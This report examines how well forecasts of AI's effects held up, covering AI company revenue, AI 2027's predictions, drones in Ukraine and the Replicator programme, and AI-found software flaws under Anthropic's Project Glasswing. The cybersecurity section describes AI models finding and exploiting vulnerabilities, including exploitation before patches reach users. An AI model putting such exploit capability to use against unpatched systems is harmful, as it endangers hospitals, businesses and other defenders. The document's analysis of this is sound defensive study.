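The median forecast was almost exact for two of the five capability tests, within 13 points for two more, and 20 points too low for Cybench. The revenue forecast was only about half the true figure, and respondents were also much too confident about revenue. Some gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer, but only 58% of the revenue ranges did, compared with 70% to 87% for the capability tests.

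One possible explanation is that people misread the question, though this was probably not the main problem. Annualised revenue is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, so for a fast-growing company it is much higher than its revenue over the past twelve months. Of the 33 respondents who explained their revenue forecasts, nine clearly had annualised revenue in mind, two clearly did not, and the rest were vague.

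The survey's starting figure was a bigger source of error. It was $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the true figure was about $6.4 billion by the end of that year. Epoch AI argues that a better baseline would not have been enough, because many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion.

The error in the median forecast can be divided more exactly between the baseline and the growth. The forecast had revenue growing from $4.7 billion to $16 billion, a factor of 3.4. Revenue actually grew from $6.4 billion to $30.4 billion, a factor of about 4.8. The baseline was therefore too low by a factor of 1.36 and the predicted growth by a factor of 1.4. These two errors were about equally large, and multiplied together they account for the whole miss.

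The forecasters' written reasons don't really show that they expected too much friction, since many just extended a growth rate. Epoch AI suggests that they had less good data on real-world effects than on benchmarks. They made the opposite mistake about public opinion, expecting far more Americans to worry about technology than did, partly because some foresaw job losses that had not happened.

### AI 2027 after its first year

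The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario from April 2025. In it, a fictional company called OpenBrain automates its own programming at the start of 2027 and has superintelligence by the end of that year. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, which the group published in February 2026, compares the scenario's first months with what had happened.

For each number in the scenario, the group estimated the actual pace of change relative to the predicted pace. For example, the scenario had the leading company's valuation reach $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, after six months, which is about a third of the predicted pace. Scores on SWE-bench Verified were further behind. The scenario had them rising from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but they reached only 74.5%. Revenue was slightly ahead of the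 prediction. OpenAI ended the year at about $20 billion, annualised, compared with the predicted $18 billion.

Overall, the group put progress at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. It averaged over categories because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, and it didn't want these to dominate. A plain average of the individual predictions gives 75%.

At 65% of the pace, the 21 months between publication and January 2027 become 32 months, and the 33 months to the end of 2027 become 51. The events predicted for 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The group expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so it moved these dates to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

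The scenario's revenue prediction was much more accurate than the AI Digest median, but the comparison is a little unfair because the scenario came out a few months later, when more recent figures were available, and predicted revenue for one company rather than three.

In the scenario, the leading company reaches $55 billion in annualised revenue and a valuation of $2.5 trillion in 2026. Actual revenue has since moved further ahead of the scenario. Anthropic's annualised revenue was $81 billion as of 31 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026), which takes the figure from the company's filing with the US financial regulator. The actual valuation is still below the scenario's, but the gap has narrowed. Landymore's *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (2026) reports that Anthropic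 sold shares to the public in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. By early December the share price had risen 45%, which implies a valuation of about $2.2 trillion.

In the scenario, AI also makes AI software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. The evidence for this is weaker, because the technical workers in METR's survey estimated their own gains, at 1.4 to 2 times, and many of them did work other than AI software research.

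### The remote worker and the hundred billion dollars

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an earlier and bolder revenue forecast in his essay *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024. OpenAI's annualised revenue had doubled in six months, from $1 billion to $2 billion. In what he called a very naive extrapolation, he reasoned that if it reached $10 billion by early 2025 and kept doubling at that rate, a big technology company could have $100 billion in annual AI revenue by mid-2026.

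He had in mind companies such as Microsoft and Google, whose AI sales are hard to separate from the rest of their business. No specialised AI company came close by his date. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), Anthropic recorded $11.56 billion in revenue in the second quarter of 2026, or about $46 billion a year. Anthropic and OpenAI together had passed $100 billion by the end of September.

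His growth rate was surprisingly accurate, but as with the AI Digest survey, much of the error was in the baseline. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $5.5 billion at the end of 2024, a little over half of what he had assumed. Doubling that every six months gives $44 billion by the middle of 2026, almost exactly what the leading company was earning, though the leader was now Anthropic. Forecasters can avoid baseline errors more easily than wrong guesses about growth.

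Aschenbrenner also expected that by 2027 AI would work like a "drop-in remote worker". A company could take it on like a new employee, and it would read messages, use ordinary software and spend weeks completing a project on its own. Companies would need to do a lot of tedious integration work to use weaker models. He thought it plausible that the remote worker would arrive and make this work unnecessary before many companies had finished it. The economic effect could then come as a sudden jump.

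The deadline for this has not passed. Judging by Epoch AI's tests on its own office work, companies cannot yet buy what he described. But they have bought a lot of what he regarded as an intermediate stage, including coding agents that still need supervision. Customers were evidently willing to do some of the tedious work, or found uses that needed little of it. Spending on AI does not measure its economic effect, so these purchases do not settle whether that effect will still come in a jump.

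### Revenue in late 2026

Of the two largest AI companies, OpenAI has recently fallen short of revenue forecasts and Anthropic appears to have exceeded them. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal outlook, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). People familiar with the matter largely blamed a lacklustre reception for its latest model, GPT-6.2. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* (2026) reports that in October Anthropic's investors had cut their year-end forecasts to about $74 billion. If that figure means annualised revenue, as its size suggests, Anthropic had already passed it by the end of the month.

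OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue figures are not directly comparable, because the companies count sales through partners differently. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, gives the example of a customer who pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider. Anthropic can record the whole $100 as revenue and list the provider's cut as a cost. On certain partner sales, OpenAI records only its own share. In September many outlets reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was $70 billion, a figure the company had adjusted upward so that investors could compare it with Anthropic's. By OpenAI's usual method it was $50 billion. Anthropic appears to lead by $31 billion when each company uses its own method, but by only about $11 billion when both count in a similar way, although the two companies' figures are a month apart.

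The difference matters because partners sell so much of Anthropic's product. Cloud companies brought in 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026). The fees Anthropic pays its partners rose by $2.7 billion from a year earlier, an increase equal to about a sixth of its revenue for those six months. Subtracting a sixth from the $81 billion leaves about $67 billion, so the figure exceeds the $55 billion in *AI 2027* under either accounting method. The AI Digest total is less clear-cut because it combines revenue from companies that count it differently.

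Another complication is that annualised revenue is extrapolated from recent sales. According to a Reuters Breakingviews report quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic takes the last 28 days of sales to customers who pay by use, multiplies them by 13, and adds 12 times one month's subscriptions. By this method, a company that sold $2 billion of usage in 28 days and $0.5 billion of subscriptions in a month (invented figures) would have annualised revenue of $26 billion + $6 billion = $32 billion, even if it had sold almost nothing a year before.

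Annualised revenue is well above recorded revenue for a company growing this fast. Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026) reports that Anthropic recorded $4.59 billion in 2025. In the third quarter of 2026 it recorded $16.96 billion, equivalent to $68 billion a year, while the annualised figure a month later was $81 billion. Anthropic cautions that the annualised figure is not a forecast. Its recorded revenue grew by 144% from the first quarter to the second and by 47% from the second to the third, so extending the spring's growth rate would have given a figure far too high by autumn.

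### What AI revenue measures

Revenue is good evidence that people want a product enough to pay for it. Customers who pay by use have to keep finding it worth the money, unlike the occasional users whom surveys count. Revenue figures also appear within weeks, while economists may argue for years about productivity.

Revenue is a less reliable measure of how widely AI has spread. More than 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic in the year to September 2026, up from about 950 a year earlier. But five customers supplied roughly a quarter of the company's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Muppidi and Hirsch's *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business*. Financial Express also reports "net revenue retention" of about 900%, meaning existing customers spent around nine times as much as a year before. Total revenue grew to about 13 times its earlier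 level over the same period, so most of the growth seems to have come from heavier use by existing customers.

Some AI revenue doesn't come from ordinary adoption. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). These customers probably include other AI developers who train their own models on Claude's answers. Agents also use more computing than chatbots, so a customer who pays by use may spend more on a task without getting a better result.

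Revenue is an even weaker measure of productivity, because it measures what customers pay rather than what they gain. The hypothetical insurer in the first section lost money in its first year with an AI tool, yet anything it paid the supplier would have counted as AI revenue. Payments from two sides in a lawsuit would also count, even if the AI only let them file more motions against each other. Revenue can also understate the gains. People who use a free chatbot may save time without adding to sales, and a price cut can reduce revenue while customers benefit more.

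AI revenue is also still small relative to the whole economy. In 2025 the annualised revenue of the three companies in the AI Digest survey rose by $24 billion, which is less than 0.1% of American GDP. A forecaster could be wrong about that increase by half and still be right about economic growth. By late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI together had annualised revenue of about $130 billion, in a world economy of $118 trillion. For their products to raise world output by 1%, customers would have to get about $9 of extra output from every dollar they spend. Some programmers may well get that much, but 80% of executives told Yotzov and colleagues that AI had not changed their firms' productivity.

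## Military drones and the enemy's response

Unlike a company that buys AI, an army has an opponent who wants its AI to fail. A forecast of a weapon's military effect therefore has to predict what both sides will do. The first results come against an opponent who has never faced the weapon. They usually get worse as the opponent learns to hide from it, jam it, deceive it or shoot it down, and they may recover when the attacker introduces a new version.

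Waymo's cars encounter floods and closed ramps more or less by chance, so more driving gives a better estimate of how often they will fail. An enemy, however, looks for ways to make a system fail and then repeats them. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, recalls that US Marines fooled an AI surveillance camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees. No number of tests on people walking normally would have predicted this, so a success rate from such tests is best read as an upper limit on how well the system will do against an enemy.

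### A forecast with and without an opponent

Suppose an army launches 1,000 drones a month, and 40% of them hit their targets in the first month (all figures here are invented). One forecaster assumes the hit rate stays at 40%. Another assumes the opponent halves it every month. A third agrees about the opponent but also expects a new version of the drone in month four that restores the original rate.

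| Hits per month, invented figures | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Month 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early success continues | 400 | 400 | 400 | 400 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Opponent halves the hit rate | 400 | 200 | 100 | 50 | 25 | 775 |
| Opponent halves it, new version in month 4 | 400 | 200 | 100 | 400 | 200 | 1,300 |

If the army never adapts to the opponent's changes, the first forecast is 16 times too high by month five. Buying more drones is an expensive remedy. An army that doubled its launches every month would keep scoring 400 hits a month, but it would need 16,000 drones in month five. Drone launches would grow rapidly while the number of hits stayed the same.

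With steady launches, the average number of hits depends on how often the army can update the weapon. A new version every two months gives an average of 300 hits a month, and a new version every six months gives 131. Even if the slower army started with a hit rate of 60% instead of 40%, it would average only 197. The speed of updates can matter more than the quality of the first version. T.S. Allen, a former US Army officer, said at a Brookings event, *Replicator and Beyond* (2025), that Ukrainians were sending out software updates in days or weeks, while such updates typically took the US Defense Department months or years.

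Real opponents don't improve on a fixed schedule. Some countermeasures cost more than the damage they prevent, and a war can end before the opponent finds any.

### Replicator's missing thousands

On 28 August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then the US deputy secretary of defense, announced the Replicator initiative, which was meant to offset China's larger numbers of ships and missiles with many cheap uncrewed systems in several domains, such as the air and the sea. The goal, according to the Department of Defense's *Hicks Discusses Replicator Initiative* (2023), was to field "attritable, autonomous systems at a scale of multiple thousands" within 18 to 24 months, or by August 2025 at the latest. "Attritable" means cheap enough to lose.

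By then the military had received hundreds, according to Allen, who had run the programme's first phase until that summer. He said at the Brookings event that thousands more were on contract and "still rolling off the assembly line". The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) gives the same figure but relies on a single former official. The Pentagon declined to supply numbers for DefenseScoop's *DOD touts ‘successful transition’ for Replicator initiative* (2025), and its inspector general's evaluation of the chosen systems is classified. If "multiple thousands" means at least 2,000, Replicator delivered less than half of its goal on time.

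In their 2026 history *Move Fast and Scale*, Hicks and her former speechwriter Sherman maintain that the programme was on track when they left office in January 2025. They say they don't know whether it met the target that August, but suggest that it may have done so since.

The Pentagon normally takes one to two years to confirm a military need and choose equipment for it. Replicator's staff did this in about four months by putting the officials concerned on one call instead of passing a memo from office to office. But speeding up this stage did not shorten the later ones, just as faster coding in a software company does not shorten the work that follows it.

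Production was one obstacle. Aditi Kumar, who helped to run Replicator, said at the same event that the maker of the Switchblade, a small drone that dives into its target, had been building it in single-digit quantities. American drone makers also depend on China for batteries and other parts, and US rules restrict the use of such Chinese parts in weapons.

Responsible Statecraft's *DoD promised a 'swarm' of attack drones. We're still waiting* summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation which found that some of the systems the Pentagon chose were unreliable, too expensive or too slow to make, and that others were unfinished or only a concept when it chose them. Kumar said the programme bet on unproven products to bring in new manufacturers. Steckler partly blames a selection committee of officers who may have lacked technical expertise. Most of the drones delivered were Switchblades, which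 cost roughly $100,000 each, while most expendable drones in Ukraine cost under $1,000. The comparison is a little unfair, because a war in the Pacific would require much longer ranges than the Ukrainian front.

The Pentagon also struggled to get software that could command large numbers of different drones together. Without it, a commander has to run each type separately, so each additional drone is less useful than the last. Training lagged too. Replicator came with no new doctrine (the military's agreed methods of fighting), and units received drones without guidance on how to use them. Allen described an army brigade whose commander counted the new drones among his most lethal weapons, but whose staff then spent about an hour listing what still needed fixing.

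Accounts differ most about purchasing rules. Hicks had promised to use existing money and create no new bureaucracy. Two officials told Steckler that this backfired, because the army, navy and air force controlled the money and insisted on their existing contracts. Two offices, one for the aircraft and one for the munition, split responsibility for the Switchblade. Hicks and Sherman reply that senators would not have accepted a more flexible arrangement. They point instead to Congress, which passed the 2024 budget six months late and no regular defence budget for 2025.

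Greenwalt (2023) foresaw much of this in *DOD's Replicator Program*, telling a House subcommittee two months after the program's launch that the Pentagon's purchasing system could not meet such a timetable except in very limited circumstances.

Almost all these obstacles were domestic. The main exception was jamming in Ukraine, which the Switchblade's early tests had not prepared it for. China has not fought Replicator's drones, so even full delivery would have left the second half of the forecast untested.

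Deliveries have since picked up. In 2026 the Pentagon sent more than 1,300 attack drones and over 100 uncrewed vessels to its Middle East command, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Delivers Over 25,000 Drones, Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM*. A newer programme, Drone Dominance, aims for more than 200,000 drones by 2027. dpa-AFX's *War Department Buys 30000 Drones, Ordering 60,000 More* repeats the official figure of 30,000 ordered by June 2026. Tech Times' *Pentagon FPV Attack Drone Orders Hit 20,000, Trail 30,000 Target* (2026) found only 20,000 ordered on the programme's own public leaderboard, with about 3,000 shipped and one of ten suppliers finished. Orders show intent, so forecasters should count accepted deliveries where they can.

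Pentagon projects are not always slow. SpektreWorks, a company with perhaps 15 employees, won a $30 million contract in summer 2025 for LUCAS, an attack drone it had reverse engineered from Iran's Shahed. The military was flying it in combat less than a year later. Unlike some of Replicator's suppliers, which started with only an idea, SpektreWorks started from a design already proven in war.

### Drones and countermeasures in Ukraine

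Russia and Ukraine have been adapting to each other's drones since the full-scale invasion of February 2022. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate from the war's second year that Ukraine was using as many as 10,000 drones a month. Steckler's figure for 2026 is roughly 9,000 a day, about 27 times as many. Most are first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers using video from the drone's camera. They are cheap, manoeuvrable and easy to mass-produce.

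Both armies responded with electronic warfare. Jamming can block satellite navigation and cut the radio link between pilot and drone, so a drone that works perfectly on a test range may be useless at the front. Because hundreds of systems operate at once, each army's jamming also interferes with its own drones.

From 2024, growing numbers of drones avoided jamming by replacing the radio link with a trailing fibre-optic cable that carries the pilot's commands and the video. Senior Ukrainian officials initially resisted these drones, as they had resisted the first cheap ones, because they seemed low-tech. Russia gained an early advantage, and demand from the front then overcame the officials' doubts. A Ukrainian-designed fibre-optic drone won the first Drone Dominance competition with 99.3 points out of 100, ahead of the runner-up's 87.5.

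Another answer was onboard guidance, which lets a drone that loses its link continue toward a target its pilot has already selected. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, estimated in March 2025 that AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from about 10–20% to about 70–80%. At the middle of those ranges, an army needs 6.7 unguided drones or 1.3 guided ones for each arrival. One Ukrainian company sells guidance modules for $300. If the drone itself costs $500 (an assumed price), guidance cuts the cost of each arrival from about $3,300 to about $1,070. A drone that arrives may still fail to destroy its target, however, and Steckler notes that the strikes' precision remains low.

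Defenders also began to use drones against drones. Shooting down a cheap drone with an expensive missile costs the defender more than the attacker, and one of Replicator's aims was to force opponents to do this. Cheap interceptor drones reduce the difference in cost. NATO forces demonstrated one such system, the AI-powered Merops, in Poland in November 2025. The American deliveries to the Middle East in 2026 included more than 24,000 counter-drone systems, about 18 for every attack drone. American planners evidently take the enemy's drones seriously, though the ratio is a poor guide to spending because the two kinds of equipment may differ greatly in size and price.

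These methods are used at the same time, rather than having replaced one another in an orderly sequence. Radio-controlled, cable-guided and partly autonomous drones all fly over the same front, where both sides also use jammers, decoys and interceptors.

### How much of this was AI?

Cheap hardware and human pilots account for most of what drones have done in Ukraine. Steckler writes that the vast majority of uncrewed systems there are far from autonomous. Ukraine trained over 50,000 drone pilots in 2025 and was still recruiting. Soldiers say a new pilot needs about three months to become minimally effective, and one analyst attributes at least 80% of a mission's success to the pilot's skill. If AI were doing most of the flying, Ukraine would presumably need fewer pilots and less time to train them.

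AI helps most clearly by letting a drone find its way and finish its attack under jamming. This builds on methods that American weapons have used for decades, such as automatic target recognition, but the technology is now cheaper and used on a larger scale. Groups of drones that coordinate among themselves remain immature. In January 2026 the head of The Fourth Law, which sells the $300 modules, called the state of swarming "overstated".

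The gain from AI guidance also depends on the baseline. Unguided drones had a success rate of 10–20% after the opponent had adapted, so much of the jump to 70–80% probably restored what jamming had taken away. AI improved results about fivefold compared with jammed drones, but it may have improved them very little compared with drones that were not being jammed.

Limited capability, as well as friction, holds back autonomous drones. Steckler reports that the best object-detection models small enough to run on small drones perform roughly 30% worse than their laboratory versions, because the drones can carry only limited computing power and battery. Smoke, rain and decoys make detection harder still. Better chips will solve some of these problems. Larger aircraft, which can carry more, will probably become autonomous sooner than the small drones that do most of the fighting in Ukraine.

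### Theories that predict limits

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz set out adoption-capacity theory, which holds that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much each unit costs and how much an armed force has to change its organisation to use it. Cheap innovations that fit existing habits spread fast. Aircraft carriers are expensive and require years of practice in a new way of fighting, so few navies operate them well.

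The US Army's experience with an older drone, the Shadow, fits the theory. In Iraq in 2006, an experimental task force paired drones with Apache helicopters. The commander of an aviation brigade that took part said the share of successful missions rose from 80% to as much as 95%. In 2014 the army began to attach Shadows to Apache units, but to give pilots extra surveillance rather than to change how the units fought. Factory owners had made a similar choice when they connected electric motors to shafts built for steam. The Shadow took a long time to launch and could not fly in some weather that the Apache could handle. Units began leaving their Shadows behind when they deployed, yet the army kept the arrangement until 2025.

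Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argued in *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?* (2016) that cheap commercial parts would not make drones spread easily, contrary to the common view. An effective military drone is hard to design and produce, and it also needs trained crews, communications, intelligence and maintenance. Countries without that support could buy the aircraft and still get little from it.

Antonio Calcara, Andrea Gilli, Mauro Gilli and colleagues considered the enemy's response in *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (2022). They describe air warfare as a competition between hiding and finding, in which attackers try to avoid detection by defenders. They argue that drones are vulnerable to competent air defence and electronic warfare, and need help from other forces to survive. They tested this argument on the wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh. Azerbaijan's drones were devastating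 in Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020, but Armenia's air defences were largely obsolete and poorly suited to stopping them. Many observers nonetheless took the drones' success as proof of a revolution.

Knowing adoption-capacity theory isn't enough to make a good forecast, because the theory identifies the obstacles but not how many months each will take to overcome. Horowitz was working at the Pentagon in 2023, and Hicks and Sherman call his input "especially influential" in judging whether Replicator was feasible. He and his colleagues concluded that enough suitable technology was already in the budget.

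### The reply from Ukraine

Ukraine is the obvious objection to these theories. Before 2022, it took one to two years to test and approve an uncrewed system. Ukraine has since cut this to as little as two weeks and opened more than thirty drone training centres. One soldier told Steckler that nobody worried about a cheap drone failing, because soldiers would just stop using it. On this view, the Pentagon's delays reflect peacetime habits, and most would disappear in a war for survival. Steckler largely agrees, though he expects parts shortages and integration difficulties to remain.

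The numbers are strong evidence against any forecast that military technology must take decades to spread. They are weaker evidence against Horowitz's theory, which predicts fast diffusion when units are cheap and organisations change. The case against Gilli and Gilli is stronger, because they were thinking mostly of more sophisticated aircraft, and Ukrainian workshops showed that very simple drones could do serious damage with much less support.

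Pressure also speeds up some things more than others. The United States agreed to the transfer of F-16 fighters to Ukraine in May 2023, but the first did not arrive until August 2024, and Ukraine needed several more months before it could fly them consistently. Danger can make people more cautious. While US warships were fighting Yemen's Houthi forces in 2024, one captain put off installing an AI-based software update because he was unsure about using it in combat.

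Fast diffusion is not an advantage if the enemy has it too. Russia also makes millions of uncrewed systems a year. Investigators have found the same Nvidia processors in Russian and Ukrainian drones, although Russia has to obtain them through grey markets. Ukraine's experience therefore supports a forecast that AI could change how wars are fought within a few years, but gives much less support to a forecast that one side will win because of AI.

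### Forecasting a decisive advantage

To predict a decisive advantage, a forecaster has to estimate how long the leading side needs to field a capability in useful numbers, how long the opponent needs to counter it, and how long the leader needs to win with it. A laboratory lead doesn't help if it ends before the weapons reach the front. Replicator's plan allowed up to 24 months for fielding, while Ukrainian units now revise their software within weeks. In computer security, both sides can change their methods without building anything, so a lead could be even shorter.

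A weapon can be decisive if the war ends before the loser adapts, and Armenia had only 44 days. Secrecy can also delay the enemy's response, so Hicks and Sherman kept most of Replicator's details from the public. As a result, members of Congress complained that they lacked the information to judge the programme, and companies could not show investors what they had sold.

AI might also let one side adapt so much faster that the other never catches up. The war in Ukraine doesn't rule this out, because neither side there has had a large and lasting lead in AI. But the leader would need better AI at every slow step of adaptation, including production and training, and the opponent would have to be unable to copy or buy that AI.

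The American air campaign against Iran in 2026 shows that speeding up one step of a military campaign can do little to decide its outcome. Steckler cites an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency who said that computer vision raised the number of targets the military could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Anthropic's Claude raised it to 5,000. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, an average of about 340 a day, or 7% of that capacity. Steckler judges that the faster strikes did not bring strategic success.

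## AI-enabled cyberattacks and the speed of defence

Hackers and defenders both work in software and can often use the same AI models. Unlike the two armies in Ukraine, they don't have to manufacture weapons or move them to a front, so delays in computer security come mostly from people, procedures and the other side's moves, and very little from logistics.

Many attacks exploit a flaw in a program that lets an outsider do something the program's owner never intended. Finding serious flaws used to take scarce experts a long time. In 2026 AI made finding them much faster, but the later steps changed little.

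### What forecasters expected

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a government agency with access to classified intelligence, published two forecasts with specific time frames. The first, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (January 2024), forecast that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of attacks within two years, mainly by improving existing methods such as fraudulent emails. The agency thought more advanced uses were unlikely before 2025 and expected the search for new flaws to keep relying on human experts in the near term. It assumed no major AI breakthrough. It also expected AI to help defenders, but did not know by how much.

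In its May 2025 report *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, the NCSC expected the most significant change to come from AI that helps people find and exploit flaws. Attackers were already exploiting flaws within days of their publication, and the agency thought AI would almost certainly shorten that time. It also foresaw a "digital divide" between systems that kept up with AI-enabled threats and a large share that did not. It called fully automated advanced attacks "unlikely to 2027", which on the British government's probability scale means a 25% to 35% chance.

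Other forecasters focused on capability. Participants in the AI Digest survey underestimated how well AI would do on hacking tasks by the end of 2025. In the *AI 2027* scenario, AI hacks almost as well as the best humans in early 2027.

### Why Anthropic held back Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that a new general-purpose model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. They included some in every major operating system and web browser, according to IT Brew's *With Project Glasswing, CSA warns IT pros to prepare* (2026). Anthropic did not release the model to the public. According to its *Project Glasswing*, it gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and more than 40 other organisations so that they could search their own software. It offered up to $100 million of free use to give defenders a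 head start. In May Anthropic said that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to stop people misusing such a model.

Some sceptics called this marketing. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates the ability to find flaws from the ability to exploit them. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. Its advantage in finding them was less clear. Twenty-one organisations together published 142% more serious flaws in April than their 2025 baseline and 262% more in May, but defenders had also begun to spend far more on searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a widely used data-transfer program that other AI tools had already checked.

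### Thousands of findings and few recorded fixes

Anthropic also used its models to search open-source software that other people maintain. The table combines Anthropic's own figures for May, including those quoted by Openwall (2026), with later counts from the company's public ledger. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck compiled the September count in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026). The November count comes from *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). The later rows exclude duplicates and withdrawn reports.

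| 2026 | Possible flaws found | Reported to maintainers | Recorded as fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 23,019 | 1,596 | 97 |
| Early September | 26,153 | 2,298 | 202 |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 5,083 | 217 |

Between September and November, Anthropic's models found almost 12,000 more possible flaws, but the ledger gained only 15 fixes. Checking and fixing flaws had become slower than finding them. By 8 October, Anthropic had found more than 29,000 candidates but reviewed only about 6,000 by hand, and it described its capacity for human review as a bottleneck. As early as May, some maintainers had asked it to slow its reports because they needed more time to write fixes.

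Anthropic also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked to receive everything. This got the reports out sooner but left the checking to the maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, had analysed 34 of his 45 reports by early November. Nineteen were not security flaws, and he had confirmed six as minor ones. Genuine flaws are also often less serious than the model rates them. Garrity found that Claude had rated 91.5% of them as high or critical severity, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3% of the same flaws.

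The count of 217 fixes is probably too low. In September Anthropic claimed 421 fixes on its dashboard when its ledger listed 202, and maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), also noted that many of the company's reports were still within the 90 days that finders customarily allow before publishing a flaw. That no longer explains much, because by September all 1,596 reports counted in May were more than 90 days old, and even 421 fixes would amount to only 26% of them.

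In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) found it strange that almost nothing had been fixed and objected that Anthropic was withholding the details. People who find vulnerabilities normally keep the details secret while users are unprotected, but this secrecy means outsiders have to rely on the company's own numbers.

### Following a flaw on both sides

An attacker has to find a flaw, exploit it and then profit from it, while a defender has to confirm the flaw, write a fix, distribute it and get it installed on every affected system.

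A flaw in business software from the American company ServiceNow shows how these steps overlap. According to SC Media's *Critical ServiceNow AI flaw exploited days after patch release*, researchers reported it on 1 April 2026. ServiceNow quickly fixed the copies it runs in its own cloud, but took until 13 July to release a fix for customers who run the software themselves. Security researchers confirmed the first attacks on 17 July.

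Publishing a fix reveals something about the flaw, so attackers may be able to exploit it before the fix reaches users. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October 2026 study of this gap in the Firefox browser. An open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, was able to exploit flaws whose fixes were public but had not yet reached users.

| Step | What was measured | Time |
|---|---|---|
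| Writing a fix | Serious open-source flaws found by Mythos Preview | Two weeks on average |
| Writing a fix | ServiceNow's flaw, for customers' own copies | 103 days |
| Installing it | Websites whose hosting company installs updates | 96% within two days |
| Installing it | Cloud websites whose owners install updates | 13% within two days, 23% within two weeks |
| Installing it | Flaws that attackers are known to have exploited | 87 days (median) |
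| First attack | Serious flaws newly exploited in the third quarter of 2026 | Three days after publication on average |

The two-week average makes fixes look faster than they are, since maintainers had by then fixed only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them, presumably including many of the easier ones. The 87-day median comes from a report by the credit rating agency Moody's, described in Infosecurity Magazine's *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*. Its data are from February 2026, before Mythos Preview, so defenders may have become faster since. The figure for attackers comes from the security company Rapid7, reported in Help Net Security's *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (2026). It covers only the 43 flaws that attackers exploited, a tiny share of those published.

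The website figures come from IPinfo's *Hosting Companies Patched PHP2Shell in Two Days. Most Cloud Servers Didn't*, which tracked tens of thousands of sites after a serious flaw in the programming language PHP was fixed on 21 October 2026. The figures are minimums because some servers install a fix without changing the version number they display. Both groups had the same software and the same fix, so nearly all of the difference must come from who was responsible for installing it.

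Owners act faster when they have a stronger reason. Google announced in October that its Chrome browser would stop trusting a security certificate. Of the American university web addresses that IPinfo checked, 88% still relied on it a week before the deadline and 9% did a day after. In the same month attackers tampered with the refrigeration systems of hundreds of French supermarkets. In France, the number of control panels for such systems that outsiders could reach over the internet fell from 1,324 to 131 within about a month, because owners disconnected them instead of updating them. The delays in the table therefore partly reflect owners' priorities and could shrink in an emergency.

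But defenders also have more patches to install. In October and November 2026, the main US database of software flaws added more than 17,000 entries a month, compared with about 4,000 a month in 2025.

### Unequal friction

An attacker may need only one unfixed system, so a defender has to fix them all. Suppose a hospital has 100 systems and each has a 95% chance of being fixed in time, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is not fixed in time is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. A big improvement, to 99% for each system, would still leave a 63% chance.

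Defenders also take a risk that attackers don't when they install a fix, because it changes a working system. IPinfo cites the US Director of National Intelligence, who said in November that patching had kept some systems from restarting during a days-long outage at the National Security Agency. An office worker can restart a laptop overnight, but a hospital can't switch off monitors while patients depend on them, and a factory loses output whenever it stops a production line.

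Differences in how quickly sectors fix serious flaws fit this explanation. Help Net Security's *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old* (2026) reports that, among customers of the flaw-scanning company Detectify, public bodies had fixed 8.3% of such flaws within 90 days of detection, manufacturers 23.9% and technology companies 37.4%. Detectify's chief executive blames the public sector's low rate on old equipment, unclear ownership, slow purchasing, a shortage of specialists and systems that are hard to take offline. Since these causes occur together, the figures can't show how much the difficulty of taking systems offline matters.

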